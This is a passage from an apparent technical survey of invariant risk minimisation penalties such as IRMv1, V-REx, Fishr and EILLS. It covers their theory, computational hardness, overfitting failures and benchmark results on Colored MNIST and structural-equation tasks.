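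They study a simple version of the problem, in which the exact covariances among the variables, and between the variables and Y, are given for two environments. The task is to decide whether some non-empty set of variables has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in both. They show how to translate any instance of 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, into this task. A fast algorithm for finding invariant sets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly too.

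The problem remains hard even when the data satisfy the condition under which EILLS identifies the correct coefficients. Allowing approximate answers does not help either, because if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reasonable prediction error in all cases. Choosing a small set of useful predictors in ordinary regression is also hard to do exactly, but there a penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients gives good predictions under mild conditions.

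The theorem implies that a fast method, including gradient descent on any of the penalties in the previous sections, must fail on some linear problems or rely on extra assumptions. This is a worst-case result and does not imply that typical datasets are hard.

#### A relaxed penalty

Gu and colleagues propose a penalty that is easier to minimise:

minimise (1/m)·Σₑ Rₑ + γ·Σⱼ ωⱼ|βⱼ|.

The method computes the weights ωⱼ before fitting the model. Each weight bounds how much predictions could vary between environments if the model included variable j. Fitting the model is then a convex problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

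The hard part is now computing the weights, and a parameter k controls how much computation goes into them. A small k is enough if the relationships among the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. Raising k to the number of variables gives the method the same guarantee as EILLS, but the amount of computation is again exponential.

In the running example, suppose the weight is 0 for X1 and ω for X2. Under the label-noise shift, the best coefficient on X2 is (5 − γω)/7. As γω increases, this coefficient falls linearly from the ERM value of 5/7 to zero at γω = 5. EILLS would instead jump from one set of variables to another.

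Gu and colleagues see value in the intermediate solutions. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background, the safest choice if the new environment could be anything. If more than half the cows in the new environment also stand on grass, a model that gives the background some weight may be more accurate.

#### Bayesian versions

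Bayesian versions of invariant regression appeared in 2025 and 2026. They assign a prior probability to every candidate set of invariant variables and assume that each set's coefficients are the same in all environments. A set that needs different coefficients in different environments fits poorly under this assumption, so its probability falls as data accumulate. The rules of probability then determine the balance between fit and invariance, so there is no penalty weight to tune. The user must still choose a prior and a noise model, and the number of candidate sets still doubles with each added variable.

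### The size of the errors along the prediction

The last criterion concerns the size of the errors. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (October 2026), Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues assume that Y is a causal function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of that function's value. The causal predictor's mean squared error is then the same whether its prediction is high or low. This can be checked in a single dataset, without dividing it into environments.

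Let R = (Y − f)² be the squared error on one example and R̄ its mean. The Cramér-von Mises penalty is

T(f) = ∫ ( E[R·1{f ≤ s}] − R̄·P(f ≤ s) )² dP_f(s),

where P_f is the distribution of the predictions. For each threshold s, the first term is the share of the total error that comes from predictions up to s. The second is what that share would be if the errors were equally large everywhere. Suppose the mean squared error is 1 for the lower half of the predictions and 3 for the upper half, so R̄ is 2. At the median, the difference is 0.5 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. The penalty averages the square of this difference over all thresholds.

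Yang and colleagues prove that T(f) is zero if and only if the mean squared error is the same at almost every value of the prediction. The objective is R̄ + λT(f).

The penalty is closely related to equal risk across environments. Each threshold s defines an artificial environment containing only the examples with predictions below s, and T(f) is zero exactly when the risk is the same in all these environments. Yang and colleagues also show that the objective equals a worst-case risk over reweightings of the data that depend on the prediction, minus a penalty for large reweightings. The objective therefore protects against some changes in the inputs, but not against changes in how the label depends on them.

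The assumption about the noise is restrictive. If some inputs have noisier labels than others, as in the examples of Wong and colleagues, the causal predictor can have a positive penalty. The same problem arises in classification. When a calibrated classifier predicts a probability p, its mean squared error is p(1 − p), which changes with p.

#### One environment

When all the variances in the running example are 1, the predictor X1 has a mean squared error of 1 at every prediction. For X2, the mean squared error at prediction x is 2/3 + x²/9, so the penalty is positive and a single environment is enough to detect the problem.

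However, the penalty detects only that X2 has the wrong scale. The predictor (2/3)X2 has a mean squared error of 2/3 everywhere and no penalty. The best predictor from both variables, (X1 + X2)/2, has a mean squared error of 1/2 everywhere and also no penalty. Its risk is the lowest, so it minimises the objective for every λ. Yang and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever all the variables are jointly Gaussian, because the errors of the least-squares predictor are then independent of the inputs.

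The method therefore relies on non-Gaussian data. It also requires every predictor with zero penalty to be uncorrelated with the noise in Y. A single dataset is not enough to check this orthogonality condition.

The first experiment uses a cause X1 and an effect X2 whose noise terms each cluster around two values. With 2,000 training examples and λ = 10⁶, the method almost recovered the causal coefficients. The table gives the mean squared error over 20 repetitions.

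| Test data | ERM | Cramér-von Mises penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2.86 | 4.01 |
| Sign of the effect reversed | 9.17 | 4.03 |
| Noise in X2 tripled, effect doubled | 8.93 | 4.02 |
| Sign reversed and effect doubled | 13.86 | 4.01 |

The causal predictor's error was about 4.01 in each case. Results were less clear with a neural network and a nonlinear relationship. In the hardest test, the error fell from 5.01 for ERM to 2.30 at λ = 5,000, which was still above the causal predictor's error of about 1. On unshifted data, the same penalty raised the error from 0.50 to 1.46.

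#### Several environments

With several environments, Yang and colleagues compute T(f) within each one and average the results. The penalty is zero if the size of the errors does not vary with the prediction within each environment, even if it differs between environments. The penalty therefore allows label noise that V-REx penalises. Under the label-noise shift, X1 has a mean squared error of 1 at every predicted value in the first environment and 4 at every predicted value in the second, so its penalty is zero.

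In the running example, one can write the penalty in terms of h = E[(Y − f)f], which is half the IRMv1 gradient with its sign reversed. Within one environment,

T(f) = h⁴ / (6√3·π·Var(f)²).

The predictors with zero penalty are therefore the same as under IRMv1 and calibration, apart from the zero predictor, which the method excludes. But the fourth power makes the penalty very small, only 0.0034 for X2 in the first environment. With both the risk and the penalty averaged over environments, X1 has a lower objective than every multiple of X2 under the label-noise shift only if λ exceeds about 70,000.

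Yang and colleagues also tested the method on gene expression in human cells, predicting the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data came from untreated cells and from up to ten experiments, each suppressing one of these ten genes. The test data came from 50 experiments that suppressed other genes, chosen because ordinary regression did worst on them. They compared the penalty with DRIG, which penalises how much the risk in the experiments exceeds the risk in untreated cells, and with a combination of the two. The table gives the mean squared error in the worst test experiment, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data.

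| Experiments in training | Pooled least squares | DRIG | Cramér-von Mises penalty | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

The penalty reduced error almost as much without any experiments as with them. DRIG improved with more experiments and did better than the penalty once there were five. Yang and colleagues used the test results to choose the hyperparameters for every method, so these figures are the best each method could do on its grid of settings. With no experiments in training, the best λ in every draw was the largest value they tried. They have no rule for choosing λ from the training data alone.

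## Penalty strength, optimisation and overfitting

Knowing where a penalty is zero is not enough to predict its effect on training, because penalties that are all zero for the right predictor can need very different weights to select it. Under the label-noise shift, X1 beats predictors that use only X2 once the penalty weight exceeds about 17 for EILLS, 62 for IRMv2 and 70,000 for the Cramér-von Mises penalty.

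### Penalties near zero weight

Wang and colleagues analyse what happens when a model gives a spurious feature only a small weight, since that is where a successful penalty should leave it. In their simplest model, the feature's coefficient is β = wθ, a product of two weights, as in a network with two linear layers. Up to a constant, the objective is

−a·wθ + ½(m + λ₄γ)·w²θ² + ½(μ + λ₂γ)·w² + ½μ·θ².

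- a is the signal, the average product of the feature and the label.
- m is the curvature of the loss.
- μ is the weight decay, which pulls both weights towards zero.
- γ is the sensitivity, which measures how much the feature's behaviour differs between environments.
- λ₂ and λ₄ are the weights of a quadratic and a quartic penalty.

Write B for m + λ₄γ. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives (μ + λ₂γ)w = θ(a − Bβ) and μθ = w(a − Bβ). Multiplying these equations and cancelling wθ leaves (a − Bβ)² = μ(μ + λ₂γ), so the size of the coefficient, which Wang and colleagues call the loading, is

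|β| = (|a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ),

or zero if the numerator is negative. The table gives the loading for a signal of 0.5, a weight decay of 0.1, and a curvature and sensitivity of 1.

| Penalty weight | Loading, quadratic penalty only | Loading, quartic penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.004 |

The quadratic penalty removes the feature at a penalty weight of 2.4, while the quartic penalty only shrinks it. When w and θ are both small, using the feature lowers the loss by about a·wθ, which is second order in the model weights. A quadratic penalty is of the same order, so it can outweigh this gain. Near zero, a quartic penalty is much smaller than the gain, so it can limit how far the feature grows but can't stop it from growing.

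The critical penalty weight is (a²/μ − μ)/γ, which depends heavily on the weight decay μ. Cutting μ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the critical weight from 2.4 to about 25, because the network can then shrink w to avoid the penalty and enlarge θ to compensate.

The critical weight also depends on the sensitivity, so the penalty can affect stable and spurious features differently. A feature with the same signal but a sensitivity of 0.1 has a critical weight of 24. Any quadratic weight between 2.4 and 24 therefore removes the spurious feature and keeps the more stable one, although a weight of 2.4 reduces the more stable feature's loading from 0.4 to 0.32.

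### Which penalties are quadratic

The same expansion applies to existing penalties. V-REx compares risks between environments. These differ by an amount proportional to wθ, so squaring the difference gives a quartic term. IGA compares gradients. The derivative of the risk with respect to w is θ times its derivative with respect to β, so the gradients differ by amounts proportional to θ and w, and squaring these gives a quadratic term.

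| Penalty | Leading term | Predicted effect as the penalty weight grows |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | Quadratic | Removes the feature at a finite weight |
| CORAL, comparing means and covariances | Quadratic | Removes the feature at a finite weight |
| CORAL, comparing covariances only | Quartic | Shrinks the feature gradually |
| Fishr | Quartic | Shrinks the feature gradually |
| V-REx | Quartic if the risks without the feature are equal | Shrinks the feature gradually |
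| IRMv1 | Quartic, with higher terms of both signs | May fall sharply or reverse direction |
| Fish | Quadratic, of either sign | May suppress the feature at first, then becomes unstable |

Wang and colleagues analyse Fish using the inner product of the gradients itself rather than the sequential updates that approximate it. The objective rewards a larger inner product, so if a feature's correlation with the label has the same sign in both environments, the quadratic term encourages the feature's weights to grow. Colour is such a feature in the training environments of Colored MNIST.

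These classes also depend on what differs between the environments. The quadratic term in IGA is proportional to the variance of E[XY] across environments. In the running example's feature-noise shift, E[X2Y] is 2 in both environments, so the quadratic term disappears. IGA would then only shrink the coefficient on X2, even in a model with weight decay and two weights per coefficient.

### Testing the predictions

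Wang and colleagues first compared predicted and measured critical weights in models with one feature. The two agreed closely, but the comparison excluded 24 of the 52 settings because they had too few usable points near the transition.

They then trained linear models with one stable feature, one spurious feature and four noise features, using either 256 or 8,192 samples in each of four environments. The penalties damaged the stable feature at lower weights when the samples were smaller. With CORAL with means, this happens because the stable feature's sample means differ by chance, even though its true mean is the same in every environment. These differences give it an apparent sensitivity of about 0.029 with 256 samples and 0.0005 with 8,192. Its signal was 0.6 and the weight decay 0.2, so the formula above gives a critical weight of about 56 with the smaller samples and 3,000 with the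 larger ones. A strong penalty can therefore remove a perfectly stable feature when there is little data.

Networks with one to three hidden layers of rectified linear units (ReLU) showed the same broad patterns on the same data, but at different penalty weights. The formulas are exact only for the linear one-feature model with squared loss. They hold for smooth networks near the point where a feature disappears, but ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere.

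The last experiment used MNIST digits with 25% label noise and a bright marker in one corner as the spurious feature. Wang and colleagues reversed the marker's link to the label at test time and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Because of the label noise, a model that reads the digits perfectly can reach an AUC of 0.75.

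When all four environments contained the same digit images with the same flipped labels, V-REx and Fishr both reached a test AUC of 0.735, compared with 0.215 for ERM. V-REx needed a penalty weight of 30,000 and Fishr needed 30 million, so the same weight can correspond to very different penalty strengths in different methods. IGA and IRMv1 lost information about the digits earlier, and CORAL without means kept using the marker over much of its range.

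Results were worse when each environment had its own images, matched to be similar. V-REx reached 0.545 at a weight of 1,000 and Fishr 0.552 at a weight of a million. Each environment also had a quarter as many images in this version, so the worse results could be due to the different images, the smaller samples or both. All these results come from scans over penalty weights, not from a rule that picks a weight using training data.

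### Switching the penalty on late

A penalty can also block a good feature at the start of training. For a single feature with coefficient β, the leading term of IRMv1 near β = 0 is β² times the average of E[XY]² across environments. This term depends on how well the feature predicts the label, not on how much that relationship varies across environments, so when β is near zero IRMv1 penalises every predictive feature, stable or not.

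The predictor cX1 in the running example shows the effect. When v and n are 1, its risk is (c − 1)² + 1 and its IRMv1 penalty is 4c²(c − 1)². The penalty is zero at c = 0 and at the correct value, c = 1, but rises to 0.25 halfway between them. If the penalty weight exceeds 2, the objective has a second local minimum near zero. At a weight of 100, gradient descent with small steps stops at c ≈ 0.0025 if it starts from zero, and reaches 1 only if it starts above about 0.5. Spurious features do not cause this failure, since X1 is the only input here.

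Training without the penalty first avoids this trap, because it carries c past the peak. This is common practice, as in Fishr's warm-up period, but it adds another setting to tune. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, report that IRMv1 usually needs an exhaustive search over the number of initial epochs (passes through the data) and the penalty weight. A penalty that is too weak does not enforce invariance, and one that is too strong stops the network from learning useful patterns.

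### Networks that fit every training example

Waiting too long causes a different problem, because a large network can eventually fit all its training data, and most of the penalties then vanish. Yoshida and Slavakis proved a bound that implies this for IRMv1, and other penalties based on errors vanish in the same way.

If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of at least 99.9% on every training example, its invariance penalties are small whichever features it uses. Its cross-entropy loss is at most 0.001 on each example, so its risks in two environments differ by at most 0.001 and its V-REx penalty is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Its IRMv1 penalty is at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ in each environment, and its confidence differs from its accuracy by at most 0.001. The Colored MNIST classifier that uses only colour, with 85% confidence, has a V-REx penalty of about 0.0075. The 99.9% network may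 rely on colour just as much and memorise the exceptions, yet its V-REx penalty is at least 30,000 times smaller.

CORAL is an exception because its penalty compares features rather than errors, so it can remain above zero when the errors are zero. However, fitting every training example can prevent invariance for a more basic reason that applies to any method.

#### Why fitting the data can rule out invariance

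Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in some problems every linear classifier learned by fitting the training data perfectly must fail, even though another method succeeds on the same data. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 and each input is

x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + Gaussian noise,

in a large number of dimensions. The core direction μ_c is the same in every environment. The spurious direction μ_s is perpendicular to it, and θ sets the strength and sign of its link to the label. The two training environments have different values of θ, such as 1 and 0. Nature draws both directions at random, and the learner does not know them. A classifier's robust error is its highest error rate over all θ between −1 and 1.

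For suitable signal strengths, noise and dimension, the following statements each hold with probability at least 99%:

1. Some learning rule classifies every training example correctly by a given margin.
2. Any learning rule that does so has a robust error of at least 1/2, no better than guessing.
3. A two-stage method that does not have to fit every example achieves a robust error below any chosen target.

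The proof starts from the fact that a learner's only information about the directions μ_c and μ_s comes from the training examples. In high dimensions, any part of the classifier that is not a combination of those examples is almost perpendicular to both directions and barely affects predictions. We can therefore write the classifier as a weighted sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. Let B₁ be the total weight on examples from the first environment, where θ = 1, and B₂ the total weight on examples from the second, where θ = 0. The classifier's component along μ_c is roughly proportional to B₁ + B₂, and its component along μ_s is roughly proportional to B₁.

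The classifier can ignore the spurious direction only if B₁ = 0. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, the classifier gets an example right mainly through that example's own weight, which has to be positive. B₁ therefore can't be zero if the classifier gets every example in the first environment right by a margin. When the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core signal, the classifier relies on μ_s at least as much as on μ_c, and its error rate is at least 1/2 when θ is −1.

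A classifier that uses only μ_c is invariant and would fit all the data, but the data are not enough to distinguish it from the many other classifiers that fit equally well.

The theorem shows only that such problems exist. It requires a spurious signal considerably stronger than the core one, unless the second environment is small or the margin is large. Wald and colleagues expect the result to extend to nonlinear classifiers but did not prove it.

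#### Evidence that penalties fail this way

The theorem applies to a penalised method only if the method fits all the training data. For IRMv1 specifically, Wald and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier can separate the training data, then with logistic loss and vanishing weight decay, the direction of the solution tends to that of the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier's boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example, and it does not depend on how the data are divided into environments.

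In simulations with 800 examples in one environment and 100 in the other, IRMv1, V-REx and CORAL had lower robust error than ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, each began to fit the training data perfectly and its advantage disappeared. IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM.

Wald and colleagues found a similar result with photographs of birds. They penalised the difference in false negative rates between land and water backgrounds, a fairness criterion closely related to invariance. The penalty reduced this difference in classifiers with fewer than about 1,000 input features, but not in larger ones, which could fit the training set.

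#### Keeping the penalty informative

The two-stage method in the theorem avoids the problem by computing the penalty on examples that the network has not fitted:

1. Split the data from each environment in half.
2. Use the first halves to train a separate classifier for each environment, which may fit its data perfectly.
3. Use the second halves to choose two numbers, v₁ and v₂, that combine the classifiers, subject to an invariance constraint.

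The last step fits only two numbers, so overfitting is no longer a concern. When the two values of θ are 1 and 0, the constraint sets v₁ close to zero and the method relies on the classifier from the second environment. On the bird photographs, a variant that used all the data in both stages still reduced the difference in false negative rates by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

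Other remedies limit what the network can memorise. *RELand* (2023), a paper on predicting where landmines lie, describes earlier attempts to find an invariant subnetwork by pruning, or to learn a random mask that filters out spurious features. It instead uses a compact model from the start. Bayesian IRM keeps the large network but replaces the single best head in the IRMv1 penalty with a probability distribution over heads. According to *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024), the aim is to account for the uncertainty caused by too little data.

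A smaller network or a Bayesian head makes memorisation less likely, but the theorem still applies if the network fits every example. Holding out data for the penalty keeps it informative even then, but leaves fewer examples for learning features.

### The conflict between loss and penalty

Even without overfitting, the average loss and the penalty usually pull the weights in different directions. Chen and colleagues treat the loss and the penalty as separate objectives. A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. They identify two reasons why adding a weighted penalty to the loss may fail to find the right predictor.

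The right predictor may not be Pareto optimal. In the two-bit counterexample of Kamath and colleagues, the predictor that uses colour has zero IRMv1 penalty and a lower average loss than the digit predictor, so no trade-off between penalty and loss makes the digit predictor optimal.

Minimising a weighted sum can also miss predictors that are Pareto optimal. Suppose three predictors have losses of 0, 0.6 and 1, and penalties of 1, 0.6 and 0. Neither of the others beats the middle one on both objectives. But the middle predictor has a lower weighted sum than the first only if the penalty weight is above 1.5, and a lower sum than the third only if the weight is below 0.67, so it never has the lowest sum.

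To address the first problem, Chen and colleagues add the V-REx penalty as a third objective and call the combination IRMX. In the two-bit counterexample, the losses of the predictor that uses colour differ between environments, so V-REx penalises it but not the digit predictor. They prove that in the two-bit problem, whatever the digit's error rate, the predictors for which both penalties are zero are exactly the invariant predictors of the original IRM problem.

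The combination also has the weakness of V-REx. No predictor makes both penalties zero under the label-noise shift of the running example, where V-REx favours X2.

To address the second problem, a procedure called PAIR replaces fixed penalty weights with adaptive ones. It first trains with the ordinary loss alone, then recomputes the weights of the three objectives at every step so that their values move towards preset proportions. In most experiments, the target was a loss 10¹⁰ times the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² times the V-REx penalty. The user still has to choose these proportions, but results were not very sensitive to them. Computing the weights from the head's gradients alone worked as well as using the whole network's, and needs less computation.

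The table gives test accuracies in percent on Colored MNIST and on a version with more reliable digits, where IRMv1 is prone to the two-bit failure.

| Method | Original | More reliable digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| IRMX, fixed weights | 65.8 | 81.6 |
| PAIR | 69.2 | 83.7 |

The combination did slightly worse than V-REx alone with fixed weights and slightly better with adaptive weights. Most of the improvement over IRMv1 on the second task therefore comes from the V-REx penalty rather than the optimiser. PAIR's advantage over V-REx on that task is also smaller than the spread between runs.

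Adaptive weights helped more clearly on six datasets from WILDS. PAIR did better than IRMX with fixed weights on all six, and had the best average rank of the nine methods compared, 2.2 against 4.5 for ERM. ERM did better than PAIR on the datasets of wildlife photographs and cell images.

### Batch size and the choice of test environment

Batch size also affects the results. Most experiments on Colored MNIST followed Arjovsky and colleagues in using all 50,000 training images for every step. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues repeated them with batches of about 1,000 in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023). The table gives accuracies in percent for some of the seven methods they tested. IRMv0 is a version of IRMv1 that trains the head instead of fixing it.

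| Method | All images in each step | Small batches |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| IRMv0 | 65.4 | 68.4 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| Fishr | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| Sparse IRM, which uses the random mask described above | 67.7 | 68.8 |

Small batches improved all seven methods and reduced the gap between the best and worst from 2.5 to 1.1 percentage points. Much of the apparent difference between the penalties therefore came from how the experiments optimised them. Small batches also did better than three techniques designed to improve training with large ones.

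Zhang and colleagues suggest that the randomness of small batches helps training escape poor local minima. The minimum near zero in the IRMv1 example above is one of these, although their experiment does not show that this particular minimum was responsible. IGA needed full batches, so small batches do not suit every penalty.

Their second objection is to the usual practice of measuring accuracy in a single test environment. An invariant predictor should perform equally well however the spurious feature behaves, and one measurement isn't enough to check this. Suppose a Colored MNIST classifier reads the digit perfectly in a random 80% of images and follows colour in the rest. Its accuracy is 62% when colour agrees with the label in 10% of images, 70% when it agrees in half and 78% when it agrees in 90%. A classifier that ignores colour but misreads some digits could score 62% in all three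 environments, so testing only in the first wouldn't distinguish the two classifiers. Zhang and colleagues therefore test each model in a range of environments and measure both its average accuracy and how much its accuracy varies.

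## Comparisons on tasks where the right answer is known

When researchers construct the data, they know which features are spurious and how well a model could perform without them. The tasks in this section differ in what changes between environments, and the penalties rank differently depending on what changes.

| What changes between environments | Task | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
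| Reliability of the spurious feature | Original Colored MNIST | IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, about equally | ERM |
| The same, plus the mix of inputs | Colored MNIST with covariate shift | V-REx | IRMv1 |
| Noise in the effects of the label | Structural equations | IRMv1 and V-REx | V-REx corrected for label variance |
| Noise in the label | Structural equations, unit test 1 | IRMv1, AND-mask | V-REx, IGA |
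| Background and class frequencies, when the invariant features determine the label | Unit test 2 | Penalty on output variance | IRMv1, IGA, AND-mask |
| Direction of the spurious features | Unit test 3 | IRMv1, given enough environments | Every method, given too few |

### Colored MNIST

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues compared their two penalties with IRMv1, ERM and training on the worst environment. The table gives accuracies in percent. The grayscale model is an ERM model whose input contains no colour information.

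| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Worst training environment | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Grayscale model | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Perfect digit reader | 75 | 75 |

These scores depend on tuning with the test environment, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. IRMv1's test accuracy also varied by 2.5 points between runs, more than the gap between its accuracy and V-REx's, so the table does not show which of the three penalties is best. All three score within about 7 points of the grayscale model.

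The training column shows how ERM fails. Colour predicts the label better than shape in training, so the best rule that uses both follows colour whenever they conflict and is right 85% of the time. ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% is above that limit, so the network also memorised some of the flipped labels.

Krueger and colleagues also varied the V-REx penalty weight. A weight of 100 gave the lowest risk in the worse of the two training environments, but higher weights made the model ignore colour more fully. Someone who chose the weight by worst-case training risk would therefore set it too low.

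Fishr does about as well as V-REx on this task. The two were half a point apart in the full-batch experiments of Zhang and colleagues. One reason to expect similar results is that matching gradient variances also drives the difference between the environments' risks towards zero, as Ramé and colleagues report. Another is that both penalties lead to X1 under a feature-noise shift such as this one.

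#### Later results with a larger network

Yoshida and Slavakis repeated the task in 2025 with ResNet-18, a standard image network far larger than the task needs, and added a version with pictures of clothing. They included Bayesian IRM and BLOC-IRM, which keeps IRM's two-level problem but simplifies the inner level. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the test environment. All figures are in percent.

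| Method | Digits, accuracy | Digits, calibration error | Clothing, accuracy | Clothing, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 57.9 | 28.4 | 54.4 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 10.4 | 74.3 | 17.8 |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1 | 10.5 | 74.8 | 17.9 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8 | 10.5 | 73.5 | 13.8 |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5 | 10.1 | 75.5 | 19.6 |
| Bayesian IRM with the v penalty | 69.0 | 10.0 | 75.9 | 19.4 |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2 | 13.7 | 67.3 | 10.4 |

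The rankings change with the dataset and the metric. BLOC-IRM was more accurate than IRMv1 on digits and 7 points less accurate on clothing, where it had the best calibration. On digits, v-IRMv1 gained more than 3 points of accuracy over IRMv1 without improving calibration. The order of the two extrapolated penalties also depends on the network, since mm-IRMv1 beat v-IRMv1 on digits when Yoshida and Slavakis used a small three-layer network instead. Differences of a few points on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence about which statistic is better.

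#### Noiseless labels

Removing the label noise changes the result much more than changing the penalty does. Ahuja and colleagues describe a version of Colored MNIST in which the label is the digit's class, so the digit contains all the information about the label. IRMv1 did no better than ERM on this version. A penalty on the variance of the network's output, which they proposed for fully informative features, performed almost as well as a reference model trained without the spurious correlation.

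### Colored MNIST with covariate shift

The original task keeps the mix of digits the same in every environment. Krueger and colleagues built three variants that also change the inputs:

- **Class imbalance** changes the share of digits from 0 to 4. This also changes how common each label is.
- **Digit imbalance** removes 0 and 5, then changes the share of 1, 2, 6 and 7 among the remaining digits.
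- **Colour imbalance** uses two versions of red and two of green, and changes how often each version appears.

The parameter p sets the amount of shift. At p = 0.5 there is no imbalance, and at p = 0 the two training environments share no inputs. V-REx clearly beat IRMv1 in all three variants, even though both used hyperparameters that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRMv1.

To check whether the settings explained the results, Krueger and colleagues drew 340 random combinations of network size, learning rate, weight decay, training length, penalty weight and the step at which the penalty starts, and tried them at each value of p. When the shift was large, no combination took IRMv1 above 50% test accuracy, the level of guessing. V-REx passed 50% in 4.4% of the combinations for class imbalance and 23.7% for digit imbalance, both at p = 0.1, and in 2.0% for colour imbalance at p = 0.2.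 V-REx can therefore succeed where IRMv1 does not, but for class and colour imbalance, a user without test labels would be unlikely to find a setting that works.

When the shift was small, V-REx had the lower success rate under a stricter criterion that also required training accuracy to exceed test accuracy. It more often learned a degenerate rule, such as predicting the opposite of the colour, which scores well at test for the wrong reason.

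This advantage depends on every label having the same 25% chance of being flipped, which gives a classifier that relies on the digit the same risk whatever the mix. When Wong and colleagues made the flip probability depend on the digit and also changed the mix, IRMv1 did better instead. Covariate shift therefore favours equalising risks only if the inputs that become more common are no harder to label than the rest.

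#### Simulated robots

Krueger and colleagues also tested the penalties in reinforcement learning, on simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The agent observed a noisy copy of the robot's state, plus one or two components of the state multiplied by a factor. The factor was 1 or 2 in the training environments and 3 at test, so the extra inputs were informative but their scale was spurious.

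V-REx beat both IRMv1 and ERM on two tasks, averaged over ten runs. The agent's behaviour determines which states it visits, so these tasks involve both covariate shift and uneven noise. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift mattered more. They tuned the hyperparameters on a third task, so these results, unlike their Colored MNIST scores, are not affected by tuning on the test set.

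### Structural equations

For linear models, we can compare the learned weights with the true ones. Arjovsky and colleagues built a set of such tasks, in which some inputs cause the label and others are its effects. Some versions add a hidden variable that influences several other variables. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on these tasks and averaged the results over seven trials. The table gives the mean squared error in the weights separately for causes and for effects, whose correct weights are all zero.

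| Task | IRMv1, causes | IRMv1, effects | V-REx, causes | V-REx, effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-noise shift | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Feature-noise shift, hidden variable | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Label-noise shift | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.039 | 19.2 |
| Label-noise shift, hidden variable | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.078 | 46.7 |

Hidden variables make little difference to either method when the noise in the effects changes, but label noise makes a very large difference. IRMv1's error on the effects rises to 0.10, which is still small, while V-REx puts enormous weights on the effects.

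The algebra of the running example explains the size of these errors. If X2 is w times Y plus noise, and only the label noise changes, equal risks require a weight of 1/w on X2, so an effect that responds only weakly to the label gets a large weight. With w = 0.2, the weight is 5 and its squared error is 25.

Krueger and colleagues tried to correct V-REx by subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's risk. Under the label-noise shift, this cut the errors on the effects from 19.2 and 46.7 to about 1, but raised the errors on the causes to 0.77 and 1.06. Under the feature-noise shift, where V-REx had worked without the correction, it raised every error to between 0.8 and 1.4.

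#### Environments that are too similar

The linear tests of Yoshida and Slavakis also included a pair of environments that differed more than the two pairs discussed earlier. On this pair, the error in the causal weights was 0.49 for IRMv1, 0.41 for v-IRMv1 and 0.22 for mm-IRMv1. IRMv1 did better here than mm-IRMv1 did on the most similar pair, so increasing the difference between environments helped more than improving the penalty. IRMv1's error still had a standard deviation of 0.84, larger than its mean, so some runs must have had large errors while others had small ones.

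#### A conflicting verdict

Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, compared IRMv1 and V-REx on four similar tasks, covering both kinds of noise with and without a hidden variable. They judged both methods more invariant than ERM on every task, and judged V-REx about equal to IRMv1 when the model observed all the variables and better when it did not. They reported nothing like the failure of V-REx under label noise.

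The difference probably comes from their measure. For two environments A and B, it weights each example in B by how much more likely its inputs are in A than in B, averages the model's outputs using those weights, and compares the result with the plain average in A. The score is the sum of the squared differences divided by the same sum for an ERM model, so a model that scores below 1 counts as more invariant than ERM.

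But reweighting B to look like A makes the two averages equal for any fixed model, including one that uses only spurious features. Tang and Liu define the measure with the mean label given the model's features, and this mean can differ between environments. Their estimate replaces it with the model's own output, so with unlimited data the differences would vanish for every model. With limited data, any differences come from sampling error, which is smaller for models with smaller outputs. Tang and Liu note that a model that ignores its inputs gets a perfect score. The error in the weights is more direct evidence, and it counts against V-REx when label noise varies.

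### The invariance unit tests

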